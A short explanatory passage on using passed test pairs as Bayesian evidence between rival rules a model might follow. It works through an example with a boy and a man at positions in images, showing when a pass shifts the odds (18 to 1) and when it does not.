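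A passed pair can also be evidence for a rule if a plausible rival rule would have failed it. Suppose rules A and B start out equally likely, and a model passes 90% of the pairs that its rule gets right and 5% of those that its rule gets wrong. If the model passes a pair with the boy at 0.2 and the man at 0.8, the odds stay even because both rules get that pair right. If it passes a pair with the boy at 0.3 and the man at 0.1, rule A becomes 18 times as likely as rule B because only rule A gets that pair right. But this second pass doesn't change the odds between rule A and a rule that compares the boy with the nearest person, because the man is the nearest person in both images.
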